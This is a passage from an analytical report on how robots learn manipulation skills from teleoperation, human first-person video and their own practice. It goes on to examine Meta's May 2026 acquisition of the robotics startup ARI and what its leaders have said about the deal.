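Developers can get training data for a robot's hands from teleoperation, recordings of people or the robot's own attempts. Teleoperation requires a robot, an operator and often a second person to watch the robot. A person with a camera can record in any kitchen without a robot, but a person's body differs from the robot's. A robot that practises alone collects data with its own body and needs few people, but it spends much of its time failing, and after each attempt something has to judge the result and put the objects back.

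In *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy*, a 2025 paper from Xiaolong Wang's group, Qiu, Yang and colleagues compared how long tasks took a person wearing a headset and an operator steering a humanoid. Picking up an object and resetting the scene took the person 4.1 seconds and the operator 19.7 seconds. Pouring a drink took them 4.9 and 37.3 seconds, respectively. Most of the delay came from converting the operator's movements into the robot's, because the system lagged and the robot's arms had a limited reach.

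The table below applies the grasping times to a working day. The staffing, the hours and the last row's pace of one attempt a minute are made up for illustration.

| Source | People | Robots | Hours each | Total hours | Grasps in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 10 | 10 | 6 | 60 | about 11,000 |
| People wearing cameras | 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 2,000 | about 1,760,000 |
| Robots' own attempts | a few | 10 | 20 | 200 | 12,000, with failures |

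The thousand people record 33 times as many hours as the operators and about 160 times as many grasps. Per hour of a person's time, the difference is much smaller, about 880 grasps against 183. The rest comes from recruiting more people, which is practical only because they don't each need a robot. A company that paid all of them would still have to pay for 2,000 hours of labour a day. The data would cost less if people were already wearing the cameras, for example in the smart glasses Meta sells. But people going about their day don't pick something up every four seconds, so their figure in the last column would be much lower.

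In this example, the ten robots are the better source if a robot learns less than 1/160 as much from a recorded human grasp as from a teleoperated one. The argument for human recordings therefore depends mostly on how much of a person's skill transfers to a robot's body.

### Open-TeleVision

Xiaolong Wang's group developed a teleoperation system, described in *Open-TeleVision* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024). The operator wears a virtual reality headset and sees live video from two cameras on the robot's head, one for each eye, so that the scene has depth. When the operator's head turns, motors in the robot's neck turn the cameras the same way. The headset also tracks the operator's wrists and fingers, and software converts their positions into joint angles for the robot 60 times a second. The researchers ran the system on a Unitree H1 with five-fingered hands and on a GR-1 with simple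 grippers. Fourier, which makes the GR-1, later became a partner of Meta.

A robot's fingers have different proportions from a person's and fewer motors, so copying the angle of each knuckle would leave the fingertips in the wrong places. At each moment t, the software instead looks for the joint angles q_t that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖α·v_i − f_i(q_t)‖² + β·‖q_t − q_(t−1)‖²

Each v_i is an arrow measured on the operator's hand, such as the one from the wrist to a fingertip, and f_i(q_t) is the corresponding arrow on the robot's hand. The factor α allows for the difference in hand size and was 1.1 for the H1. If the operator's thumb and index fingertips are 4 cm apart, the software tries to put the robot's 4.4 cm apart. The second term, weighted by β, discourages sudden jumps from the previous joint angles. The five-fingered hand uses seven arrows, while a gripper needs only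 the one between the thumb and index finger.

Four graduate students tried the system after about five minutes of practice. With video for both eyes, they sorted a set of cans in 66 seconds on average, compared with 91 seconds with a single camera. They also succeeded every time at taking tubes out of a box and passing them from hand to hand, compared with half the time with a single camera. Depth perception also helped the trained robot. An H1 that had learned from these recordings folded a towel in all five test runs. When the researchers trained it on one camera's images, it failed in two of five runs, tending to press its hands too hard on the table.

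One of the researchers, in Boston, used the system to control an H1 in San Diego, about 3,000 miles away. Operators can therefore work far from the robot, but each still needs a robot to control. Cheng and colleagues listed the lack of touch feedback as a limitation. Headset teleoperation has developed since then, but *CaFe-TeleVision* (2025) still rates streamed stereo video as more faithful than a 3D reconstruction of the scene.

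SiliconANGLE speculated that a headset system from Xiaolong Wang's group may have been one reason for Meta's purchase, since Meta's display glasses could in theory show their wearer what a robot sees. The group used the system to collect the robot data for both of its 2025 papers on learning from people.

### Turning a person's hand into robot commands

Smart glasses or a headset record video from the wearer's point of view and estimate the positions of the head and hands. The head keeps moving, so software first converts every hand position to fixed coordinates. Otherwise, a resting hand would seem to move whenever the wearer leaned forward.

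The wrist position then becomes a target for the robot's wrist. The software uses inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles that would put the robot's hand there, and sends them to the arm as commands. It matches the fingers with the same kind of method as Open-TeleVision. For a two-fingered gripper, it can measure the gap between the thumb and index finger and treat a small gap as a closed grip.

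Even when all of this works, the robot may be unable to use the resulting movement. People move about four times as fast as a teleoperated humanoid, so Qiu and colleagues slowed the human recordings by a factor of four. Without this change, their robot switched between human and robot speeds and became unstable. It picked up a box from a difficult position in only 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 with the change.

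People also lean and twist without noticing as they reach. The robot in these tests kept its legs and waist still, so the researchers asked their volunteers to sit upright. They expected this restriction to matter less as whole-body control improved. The group's AMO controller, which bends the torso to extend a robot's reach, came out later the same year. Combining it with this work would let people record more naturally, and is an obvious thing for the ARI team to try.

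### EgoZero: no robot data

In *EgoZero*, Liu, Adeniji and colleagues (2025) tried the most ambitious version of the idea, training a robot without any robot data. The work came from Pinto's group and used Project Aria glasses, which Meta makes for research. For each of seven tasks, people recorded 100 demonstrations in about 20 minutes. A single robot arm with a gripper then opened an oven door in 13 of 15 attempts, put a slice of bread on a plate in 11 and swept a board with a small broom in 9. Across all seven tasks, it succeeded in 74 of 105 attempts, or 70%.

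The researchers mark a few points on the object, and software calculates their positions in space from how they shift as the wearer's head moves. The policy takes these points as input, instead of the video, and learns to output positions for the thumb and index finger. Represented this way, a human hand and a metal gripper are almost the same. A policy trained directly on images from the same demonstrations and a version of EgoZero trained without random shifts and rotations of the scene each failed all 105 attempts.

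The method assumes that the object stays still until the hand grips it, which rules out catching a rolling object. Its estimates of the hand's position are also off by 1 to 2 cm, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents high-precision tasks.

Later work has moved to two arms. *HumanEgo* (2026) also starts from minutes of video from Aria glasses, but it replaces the person's arms in the images with virtual grippers before training the policy.

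### The San Diego studies: mixing people and robots

Qiu and colleagues in Xiaolong Wang's group collected 26,824 short demonstrations from people and 1,552 by teleoperating robots, and trained one policy on both. The H1 had to pass a cup from hand to hand, pick up objects from the side and from above, and pour a drink. In settings similar to the robot data, the policy did little better than one trained only on robot data, succeeding in 49 of 60 attempts compared with 42. In new settings, such as those with an unfamiliar tablecloth or object, adding the human demonstrations raised successes from 59 to 101 out of 170. Pouring improved most, from 1 in 10 to 8 in 10.

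The researchers describe this as a relative improvement of nearly 100%, but the counts work out to 71%. The two policies also received the robot's pose in different forms, so the human recordings may not account for all of the improvement. The result is still the best direct evidence from ARI's founders because it comes from a real humanoid with fingers.

One of the paper's authors, Jian Zhang of Apple, is probably the same robotics researcher who joined Meta Robotics Studio six months later. If so, someone at the studio had worked with two of ARI's founders well before the purchase.

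Four months later, *EgoVLA* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave human video a larger part in the training. It used a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The researchers first trained the model to predict people's hand movements, using about 500,000 examples from existing datasets that included footage of people assembling furniture and using tools. They then trained it further on 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each of 12 tasks. They tested it only in simulation, on a virtual H1. Short tasks involved one action, such as flipping a mug, and long tasks involved several, such as sorting cans. The table shows success rates in rooms that matched the training data.

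| Training data | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human video and all robot demonstrations | 78% | 46% |
| No human video, all robot demonstrations | 65% | 27% |
| Human video, half the robot demonstrations | 48% | 7% |
| Human video, no robot demonstrations | 0% | 0% |

Removing the human video lowered success on the long tasks by 19 percentage points, while removing half of the robot demonstrations lowered it by 39. Without any robot demonstrations, the model failed at every task, including pouring, which people in the videos had done. The human video made a bigger relative difference in unfamiliar rooms, where the model succeeded at long tasks 29% of the time with it and 11% without it. This fits Qiu and colleagues' earlier finding on the real H1 that human recordings mainly helped the robot cope with situations its own data didn't cover.

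EgoVLA needed footage with labelled hand positions, which is much scarcer than ordinary video. *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025) avoids the labels by extracting the path of the object a person moves. Training on those paths gave better results than training the same robot model from scratch. *PhysBrain* (2025) turns raw first-person video into structured training examples and reports that a model trained on them needs less robot data afterwards. The paper also gives the difference between human and robot bodies as the reason developers can't use such video directly.

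### Does human data scale?

The most informative test came from a competitor, Physical Intelligence, which develops robot foundation models and published the work on 16 December 2025. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated a person as one more kind of robot, with no special method to make people look or move like robots. They trained the company's π0.5 model on a mixture of half human recordings and half robot recordings of related tasks.

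The human recordings totalled only 14 hours and covered situations missing from the robot data. The robot had learned to put eggs into cartons, for example, but had never sorted them by colour. After it was trained on videos of people sorting eggs, its accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing new objects off a table rose less, from 53% to 63%.

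The researchers then repeated the experiment with models trained on less varied robot data. Adding human recordings gave no benefit when the model had trained on no robot data or on only a quarter of the variety. The gains appeared once the model had trained on most of the available scenes and tasks, and grew again when the researchers added data from other types of robot. Kareer and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal representations of people and robots, which are separate after a little robot training but overlap after a lot. The overlap means that what the model learns from one can apply to the other.

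By this account, human recordings become useful because of robot recordings and don't replace them. That is more encouraging for anyone with a large store of robot data than for a company hoping to do without one.

Kareer and colleagues also compared human recordings directly with recordings from the target robot. The human recordings were nearly as good for the eggs and the dresser, but on the table-clearing task the score was 25% with human data and 65% with robot data. The human recordings were also more controlled than everyday life, because people repeated each task on purpose and kept their hands in view of the camera. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how useful recordings would be from a thousand people wearing camera glasses while they make dinner.

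Work in 2026 has aimed for much larger datasets. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (October 2026) cites Dyna-2, a project whose title refers to a "1-million-hour scaling law" for models that predict both scenes and actions. A million hours is about 70,000 times the length of Kareer and colleagues' human recordings. It is unclear from the title alone how much of the data shows people, or how much better a robot becomes at a household chore.

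### Learning to grasp in 50,000 tries

A policy that copies demonstrations can at best do as well as the demonstrator. Its small errors also add up and take the robot into positions that no demonstration covered. The robot's own attempts include those positions. In describing the ARI team's work, Meta used the word "self-learning", which SiliconANGLE explains as training through trial and error.

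Pinto had worked on this since the early days of deep learning in robotics. *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015), by Pinto and Abhinav Gupta, describes a robot that made 50,000 attempts to grasp objects over 700 hours, producing 40 times as much data as earlier studies had used. The resulting network picked up new objects 66% of the time, which was impressive in 2015, and the work showed that a robot could produce its own training data for weeks. But grasping suits this method unusually well because each attempt is short and it doesn't matter much where the object lands afterwards.

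### π∗0.6: judging each action

Making coffee takes longer and can go wrong in more ways. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, described how Physical Intelligence trained a VLA on such tasks with reinforcement learning on real robots. (The company has since released a newer model, *π0.7* (2026).)

The robot attempts the task, and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. Each step costs one point, and failure costs a large penalty at the end. A second network, called the value function, learns to predict the total from any point in the attempt. If success is likely, its prediction is roughly minus the number of steps left. The researchers use it to judge individual actions:

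advantage = reward over the next N steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has a value of −100, meaning about 100 steps to go. Ten steps later it has paid 10 points and its value is −70. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, so those ten steps did the work of thirty. If the shirt had slipped and the value had dropped to −120, the advantage would have been −10 − 120 + 100 = −30. (The real system scales the values to lie between −1 and 0, but the logic is the same.)

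The researchers label each action as good or bad according to whether its advantage passes a threshold, and train the policy on all the actions and their labels. They then run the robot with the label set to "good", so the policy can learn from failures without copying them. Operators still take over by teleoperation to correct mistakes, and the system always labels their corrections as good.

The final model completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as a version that had learned each task from demonstrations, with roughly half the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The success rate was above 90% on all tasks except the varied laundry. Throughput in folding T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each, without any human corrections.

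However, people still judged the attempts, stepped in when things went wrong and put the objects back. Amin and colleagues say the system isn't fully autonomous. The system also began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, so the robot's own attempts refined a skill it mostly already had.

### ENPIRE: automating the laboratory

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to remove people from that loop. Their Nvidia-led project, *ENPIRE*, gives real robots to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. The agents had to learn tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie.

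People first help set up each task by supplying a few minutes of recordings of successes and failures. An agent uses these to write a program that tells the two apart. A policy learns whatever the program rewards, including a near miss that looks like a success. To avoid such mistakes, the program for threading a zip tie checks two camera views. The program for the pins combines the camera image with the height of the gripper and an estimate of force.

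The agent also writes a routine to reset the scene, usually to just before the hardest part, so that the robot spends its time practising that part. Fixed limits on the robot's movements keep the attempts safe. If the robot crosses one, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins.

After that the agents work without people. They read the logs, change the training code and test the result on the robot. Xiao and colleagues report a success rate of 99% when the robot is allowed up to eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 44% of single tries would reach 99% within eight. The tries aren't independent, since the robot can react to what went wrong, and for the pins the researchers required 50 successes in a row. Still, retries suit a pin much better than a full glass of water, because the robot can't try again after dropping the glass.

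Adding robots made the learning faster but less efficient. The block-pushing task took about five hours with one robot and two hours with eight, so total robot time rose from about 5 hours to 16. Robots stood idle while the agents read each other's results, and the agents' computing costs rose faster than the number of robots. All three coding agents solved the task in a simulator, but two failed on the physical robot, where friction and the block's movement varied between attempts.

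Wear is one reason such conditions change. Collisions loosen or scratch parts, and a policy that depends on one gripper's exact grip may do worse after a repair. Amin and colleagues thank their technicians for maintenance and repair, work that success rates don't measure.

Failed attempts would be riskier with a humanoid, because it can fall over, perhaps onto someone. The robots in the π∗0.6 and ENPIRE experiments were pairs of arms on a fixed base, and a simple limit on their movement prevents most accidents. The founders trained their balance policies in simulation for this reason, but simulators are least reliable for the contact between fingers and objects, which is the part that needs practice.

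### Beyond teleoperation alone

Xiaolong Wang's claim is modest if "not just from teleoperation" is taken literally. The founders' papers and Physical Intelligence's experiments support it fairly well, since recordings of people helped robots use their skills in new homes and on new objects, and practice made the robots faster than demonstrations had.

The stronger claim that recordings of people can supply most of what a robot needs remains unproved. Testing it would require spending the same amount on human recordings and on teleoperation, then comparing the resulting robots, which none of these experiments did. Teleoperation has also scaled further than its critics might suggest. At the illustrative rate of 60 hours a day for ten robots, recording 10,000 hours would take 167 days, or 17 days with a hundred robots. Meta could afford to do this, and a much smaller company already has.

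There is also less evidence for hands than for grippers. Qiu and colleagues tested five-fingered hands on a real robot, and Yang and colleagues tested them in simulation, but the other results come from grippers. This gap may matter less to Bosworth, who has doubts about elaborate robot hands.

Touch is harder to learn from videos of people. Kareer and colleagues found it difficult to judge from video how far a person's hand had closed around an object, so their model learned when to open and close its gripper only from robot data. A robot may learn how hard to squeeze best from its own attempts, because an operator using a system like Open-TeleVision can't feel the object either.

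## The May 2026 acquisition and the job Meta gave the team

Meta bought ARI on 1 May 2026, after its founders had been running the company alongside their university research for about a year. Bloomberg reported that Meta did not disclose the price.

### The company and its founders

Lerrel Pinto, Xiaolong Wang and Xuxin Cheng founded ARI in May 2025, with Pinto as chief executive. Most reports of the deal name only Pinto and Wang. The investment firm AIX Ventures was the first institution to commit money, according to Humanoid Guide's *Meta humanoid robotics push deepens with ARI AI startup deal*, and Chowdhry, in *Assured Robot Intelligence Joins Meta*, says it led a group of investors. Neither source gives the amount invested. AIX and Meta declined to comment on the sale price, so it is unclear whether ARI's investors made a large profit or only got their money back.

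The startup had about 20 employees. Quartz reported that they worked mainly in San Diego and New York, where Xiaolong Wang and Pinto had their university groups. All of them moved to Meta, according to The Decoder.

ARI was Pinto's second robotics company. He had co-founded Fauna Robotics, which developed a small humanoid called Sprout, and left in 2025. Amazon bought Fauna in March 2026, less than two months after Sprout's launch, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026). Sprout can dance, pick up toys and walk around, although someone was operating it remotely when the AP photographed it in New York that January. Pinto joined Meta about a month after Amazon's purchase, when Meta bought ARI, which had never shown a robot of its own.

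### What ARI had built

Very little is public about ARI's products. On the day of the deal, SiliconANGLE noted that the company's website was a single page with no information about its software. ARI said it developed AI for robots in "high-value labor markets", but that phrase could cover anything from warehouses to hospitals.

The most specific description of ARI's work came from investor Nick Crance, a partner at AIX Ventures. According to a summary by index.vn, he told Business Insider that the company focused on high-precision dexterity and manipulation. Crance had an interest in making ARI sound good, but he had presumably also seen its work. Waters (2026), in *Meta Pushes into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup*, adds that ARI was developing foundation models for humanoids, including systems for physical tasks such as housework.

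When Xiaolong Wang announced the sale, he wrote that ARI had learned from "deep customer engagements and real-world deployments", but he did not name a customer, a robot or a task. The deployments could have been anything from months of paid work to a two-week trial supervised by an engineer.

The founders' papers show what the founders knew how to do, not what ARI had built. An H1 folding a towel in a San Diego laboratory isn't evidence that an ARI customer had a robot doing the same. ExBody, ExBody2 and Open-TeleVision came out in 2024, before the company existed. The later papers also came from university groups, and Pinto was still an assistant professor at New York University in February 2026, while he was running ARI.

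Pinto gave a better idea of the company's direction in a talk at Rutgers University that month. The Bloustein School's *Guest Speaker Lerrel Pinto* (2026) summarises his argument that the field's reliance on teleoperated data "is hitting a wall". Such data is slow and expensive to collect and covers a narrow range of situations, and researchers don't know which demonstrations matter. He wanted robots to learn directly from people, to use touch as well as vision, and to plan ahead instead of only reacting. The talk was about research and doesn't show that ARI had a product that did any of this.

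### Meta's description of the job

Meta described ARI as a company "at the frontier of robotic intelligence" whose work should let robots "understand, predict, and adapt to human behaviors in complex and dynamic environments".

The second sentence is awkward, and news outlets simplified it in different ways. The fullest version is in *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Startup*, a repost of an Engadget article. It quotes a Meta spokesperson who said ARI would bring "deep expertise in how [it] can design [its] models", and continues with "frontier capabilities for robot control and self-learning to whole-body humanoid control". Waters listed three separate subjects instead. ICTbusiness' *Meta Acquires Startup Assured Robot Intelligence* describes the work as "extending to" whole-body control, which is probably closer to what Meta meant.

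**Model design.** The bracketed words presumably replace "we" and "our". If so, the team's job would be to help Meta design its own robot models, more than to finish a product that ARI had started. PYMNTS's *Meta Acquires ARI to Fuel Humanoid Robot Push* cites a Bloomberg report that Meta also planned to use ARI's technology alongside its own robot software and hardware, so the team may do both.

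Designing a robot model means choosing what the network receives (camera images, joint angles, perhaps touch), what it outputs and how often, and what mix of human recordings, teleoperation and practice to train it on. These choices can determine whether a robot works at all, as the form of the commands did in Nvidia's SONIC experiments.

**Robot control** is the broadest phrase in the statement. It covers any software that turns a goal into movements, whether the robot is a humanoid or a single arm bolted to a table. For the ARI team, it would probably mean training policies and getting them to run fast enough on a real robot. A policy that issues 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each one. If a large model takes half a second to interpret a camera image, the robot needs 25 commands before the next interpretation arrives, so a smaller, faster network usually has to control the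 movement in between.

Meta did not define "self-learning". SiliconANGLE took it to mean trial and error, but the word also resembles "self-supervised learning", which has a wider meaning and covers any training where the signal comes from the data itself instead of from human labels. For example, a model can learn this way without a robot by predicting the next frame of a video.

Pinto's career fits both meanings. MIT Technology Review's *Lerrel Pinto* credits him with getting robots to create and label their own training data. For example, a robot can try to pick up a cup, then label the attempt by checking whether its gripper is holding anything. The two meanings would lead to quite different work at Meta, though. Trial and error would require a room full of robots, with some way to judge each attempt and put the cups back. Learning from unlabelled video would mostly require recordings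 and computing power. Trial and error seems more likely because Meta paired the word with "robot control", but Meta could easily have meant both.

eWeek's *Meta Buys Robotics Startup ARI in Push Toward ‘Physical AGI’* (2026) presents whole-body humanoid control as the problem Meta hoped ARI would solve. But Meta already had BFM-Zero, which Lindahl describes as a single model that can guide a robot through many tasks without retraining. The useful addition would be a controller that moves the legs and torso to help the robot use its fingers.

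Meta didn't mention hands, dexterity or manipulation in its description of the team's job, even though Crance said that dexterity and manipulation were ARI's focus and Bosworth had called them the main obstacle to a useful humanoid. Meta may have counted the hands as part of the whole body. It would be odd to buy a company that specialised in manipulation and then give the team some other job.

The words "understand, predict, and adapt" refer to human behaviours, and strictly, they describe ARI's technology rather than the team's job. Read plainly, they mean that a robot should cope with the people around it. Suppose someone reaches for a glass just as the robot does. If the person's hand moves at half a metre per second and the robot takes half a second to respond, the hand will move 25 cm before the robot responds. The robot has to recognise the reach, estimate where the hand is going and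 then wait or choose another object.

The founders' robot papers contain little work of this kind. ExBody's robot shook hands and danced with people, but it followed recorded arm movements and did not predict what its partner would do. Xiaolong Wang's earlier work in computer vision is closer. UC San Diego's *Faculty Profiles* lists among his interests human activity analysis, the actions a scene makes possible, and how people interact with objects.

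The phrase could also refer to learning from people. EgoVLA, from his group, first learned to predict people's hand movements. A prediction of what a person would do next with a dirty plate is a good guide to what a robot should do with it. "Adapt to human behaviors" fits this reading less well, but the founders' most relevant results were in predicting what people do.

### What Meta left out

Meta gave no target for this work, such as a task the robot should manage or a success rate it should reach. It did not say when it expected results, how much it would spend, or which robot the team would use. The Information later reported the prototype built with Fourier. Humanoid Guide's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence for humanoid push* points out that Meta gave no product schedule and did not explain how it would combine ARI's models with its existing work.

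Some reports of the deal mention Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, which the company had just raised by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. Quartz and Waters both attribute the increase to more expensive components and additional data centres, and neither gives a figure for robots. eWeek writes that much of the planned spending was moving from the metaverse to physical AI, but that seems to be wrong. Meta was also about to cut roughly 10% of its staff. The ARI team may well have had access to a lot of computing power, but the spending forecast doesn't show that it had a large budget.

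### Clearing a table

Meta put the team in MSL and said it would work closely with Meta Robotics Studio. MSL and the robotics group were already working together on a world model. According to index.vn's summary, Business Insider described MSL and Reality Labs as separate divisions that were growing closer because of AI hardware and robotics, and said that Meta had expanded a hardware team for MSL.

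No report describes who does what. The table below shows how the work might divide if Meta wanted a humanoid to clear a dinner table. The middle column is inference, and the last column gives the reported facts behind it.

| Part of the task | Likely team | Reported basis |
|---|---|---|
| Building the arms, hands and cameras | Robotics Studio | Meta's robotics engineers work on hardware, sensors and software |
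| Interpreting "clear the table" | Other MSL groups | MSL develops Meta's general AI models; no report links them to this job |
| Choosing what to pick up and how | ARI team | Meta expects help with model design |
| Moving the arms while staying balanced | ARI team and Robotics Studio | Meta names robot control and whole-body control |
| Practising and judging attempts | ARI team for the method, Robotics Studio for the robots | Meta names self-learning |
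| Stopping safely after a fault | Robotics Studio | Meta planned safety tools before the deal; no report says who builds them |

The table might have a plate, a half-full glass and a phone on it, with one person still sitting there. A general model interprets the instruction and has to infer that the phone should stay and that the person may not have finished the drink. This mostly requires language, vision and common sense, which MSL's other researchers know more about than the ARI team does.

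The next model plans to take the plate first and approach it from the left, away from the person's elbow. It passes a movement to a faster policy, which bends the waist, shifts the hips back to keep the robot upright and closes the fingers around the rim. Most of the founders' published work would be useful at this stage. But the policy can use only what the studio's robot provides. If the fingertips have no pressure sensors, the policy has to estimate its grip from the cameras and the effort of the finger motors.

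If the plate slips, the policy may have squeezed too gently, the rubber on the fingertips may have worn smooth, or the camera may have shifted by a few millimetres since the last calibration. The ARI team would have to fix the first problem and the studio the other two, but all three could look much the same in the recording. Engineers from both groups would need to look at the same robot, probably in the same room. This is a good practical reason for Meta to have said the two groups would work closely together.

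Hardware changes would cause similar trouble. If the studio switched to a hand with shorter fingers, the team would have to recheck every grasp and might need to collect new data. If the team couldn't get the robot to lift plates reliably without better touch sensing, the studio would have to redesign the hand. It is unclear who would decide in such a case. The team was under Alexandr Wang, while the studio had developed under Bosworth, and Meta has not said whether the studio's robot must use the team's models.

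The most likely reason Meta put the team in MSL rather than the studio is that large robot models need the same computing power, training software and expertise as other large models, and MSL had most of these. The team would also be close to the people building the general models that might one day give the robots instructions. The disadvantage is that the robots belong to another group, and a robotics team can't do much without regular access to robots.

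### Xiaolong Wang's reasons for selling

Xiaolong Wang announced the sale in posts on X and LinkedIn, writing that ARI had set out a year earlier to "achieve physical AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do the full range of things a person's mind can do. The Decoder describes physical AGI as AGI built for the real world. Wang did not define the term further or give a test for it, so it reads more as an ambition than a measurable goal.

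He argued that ARI had learned from its work with customers that it needed a general-purpose physical agent, a single system that could do many kinds of work. He believed this agent would be a humanoid, and that the way to train it at scale was "learning directly from human experience, not teleoperation alone". In his view, Meta had the "key components" to make this possible, so ARI joined MSL "to help bring personal superintelligence into the physical world".

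The first step is plausible for a company of 20 people. If one customer wants boxes packed and another wants cables plugged in, a small team can spend all its time making a separate model for each. But several independent startups were already trying to build general-purpose models. Business Insider named Physical Intelligence, Generalist AI and Genesis AI, which develop models for robots of various shapes. So the need for a general model doesn't explain why ARI had to join a large company.

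It also doesn't explain why the robot should be a humanoid. The usual argument is that homes and workplaces suit the human body. Wang's interest in human recordings adds a second argument, because the more a robot resembles a person, the less a person's movements have to be changed in software before the robot can use them. That is reasonable, but much of the evidence so far is against it, since EgoZero and Physical Intelligence both got useful results from human recordings on robots with simple grippers.

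He did not adopt his preference for human data to please a buyer. Pinto had made the same case in stronger terms at Rutgers three months earlier, and both founders' groups had published work on it in 2025. The sale made the preference more practical, because a startup would have had to pay people to record themselves, while Meta already made glasses with built-in cameras.

Wang did not say which parts of Meta's "ecosystem" he meant. Smart glasses are an obvious candidate, since Pinto's group had used Meta's research glasses for EgoZero, and computing power and the studio's robots are others. Chowdhry writes that ARI had concluded it needed more infrastructure than an independent startup could assemble. That would explain the sale better than anything he quotes from Wang, but it appears to be Chowdhry's interpretation. A founder announcing a sale is also unlikely to mention a shortage of money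 or customers. There is no evidence that ARI had either problem, but too little is public to rule them out.

### Did Meta mainly buy the people?

Waters writes that the deal seems aimed more at talent and technical expertise than at a finished robot product, and Humanoid Guide thought so too. Most of the evidence supports this. ARI was a year old and had no public product. Its whole staff moved to Meta, and Meta emphasised ARI's "deep expertise" in its statement.

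The acquisition also fits Meta's other robotics hiring. Meta had recruited Kim from MIT, Zhang from Apple and Kumar from Tesla one at a time, while buying ARI brought in a group that already worked together. Xiaolong Wang had previously held a Facebook Fellowship and collaborated with Facebook AI Research, as FAIR was then called, according to his university profile.

Bloomberg reported that Meta planned to use ARI's technology, which is the main evidence that Meta wasn't only buying talent. A year of work with customers could have given ARI useful training data, or at least a good record of what goes wrong outside a laboratory. But robot software goes out of date quickly. ExBody, new in February 2024, had a successor by the end of that year. Even if ARI's models were excellent in May 2026, the people who could build the next ones probably mattered more to Meta.

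This reading is compatible with Wang's account, which is about why the team wanted to join Meta rather than why Meta wanted the team. Competition may have added urgency, since Amazon had bought Pinto's previous company only weeks before. But the reports don't include the date Meta and ARI began talking, so the timing could be a coincidence.

### Steering a robot through smart glasses

SiliconANGLE's guess about the headset system from Xiaolong Wang's group suggests a more specific motive, to let people steer robots through Meta's smart glasses. Wang had given a talk about the system in 2025, the year Meta launched its Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses. The glasses come with a wristband, the Neural Band, that lets the wearer control them with hand gestures, and SiliconANGLE thought a future version might control a robot's arms.

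Someone could probably build this, but it doesn't explain the purchase well. Open-TeleVision's operators did much worse without a separate image for each eye, and a small screen in a pair of glasses would have to overcome the same problem. The system also relied on detailed hand tracking, which gives much more information than a few gestures. Wang's group had already published the method, so Meta could have built its own version without buying a company.

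The founders' statements are stronger evidence against it. Wang wanted to go beyond teleoperation, and Pinto had called collecting more of the same robot data "a dead end", so it would be strange for Meta to buy their company mainly to have more people steer robots.

A more modest version is easier to believe. Robots in homes will sometimes get stuck, and a person wearing glasses could look through the robot's camera, see that a fork has jammed the dishwasher drawer and tell the robot to pull it out. The person would need only a few simple commands instead of controlling every finger continuously, and the robot could learn from the correction. The glasses could also record their wearer doing the dishes, which is the kind of data the founders had been asking for.

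## Alexandr Wang on the move to physical AI

Alexandr Wang runs MSL, so he became responsible for the ARI team when Meta bought the company. He has said very little about robots in public. Bosworth and Xiaolong Wang have each explained why Meta should build humanoids, but Alexandr Wang's reasons mostly have to be inferred from his comments on Meta's other AI products.

### His statements on robots

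On 1 May 2026 Alexandr Wang reposted Xiaolong Wang's announcement of the sale on X and welcomed ARI to MSL. PYMNTS quotes him as adding, "Excited to build physical with [Pinto and Wang] and the whole team!" A noun seems to be missing after "physical", possibly "AGI", since The Decoder reports that Xiaolong Wang's post used the phrase "physical AGI". The repost is Alexandr Wang's clearest first-hand statement on the subject, but it gives no reason, product or date.

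Twelve days later he gave his first long interview about his year at Meta, on the Core Memory podcast. The show's description, in Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), mentions his quarrel with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Meta's pay packages and the work Meta still had to do, but not robots or ARI. In a written summary, *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, SuanNi paraphrases him as expecting superintelligence to bring worldwide abundance and linking AI breakthroughs to robotics and to brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine. The pairing of robotics with brain-computer interfaces suggests a long-term hope more than a plan for the next year or two.

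In October he and Zuckerberg talked for more than two hours with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) divides the interview into twelve chapters, none about robots. The closest is a chapter of about seven minutes on what comes after the smartphone, and the episode's description gives smart glasses as the example of new hardware.

The ARI deal moved MSL from AI that thinks and talks towards AI that also acts physically. That fairly paraphrases what Alexandr Wang welcomed in May, but there seems to be no first-hand record of him putting it that way.

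### From personal superintelligence to robots

Meta's stated goal for MSL is "personal superintelligence". In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India, Alexandr Wang described this as "AI that knows you, your goals, your interests" and helps with whatever you are doing. His examples, in The Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang's Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026), were keeping to a health plan, organising an event, and having more time to fish, paint or travel, all of which a phone app could help with.

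Wang gave a broader version to the podcast host David Senra on 5 October. Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026) published the interview in Chinese translation. He said that everyone has things they want to do and things they have to do, and that AGI should take over many of the latter. He was explaining that Meta was well placed because people use Instagram and WhatsApp for things they want to do. Laundry, cleaning and washing up are also things people have to do, but no app can do them, so they are probably the most natural link between his goal and a household robot.

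Xiaolong Wang made the link directly when he wrote that ARI would help bring personal superintelligence into the physical world. The full argument might go like this, although it is a reconstruction and not something Alexandr Wang has set out:

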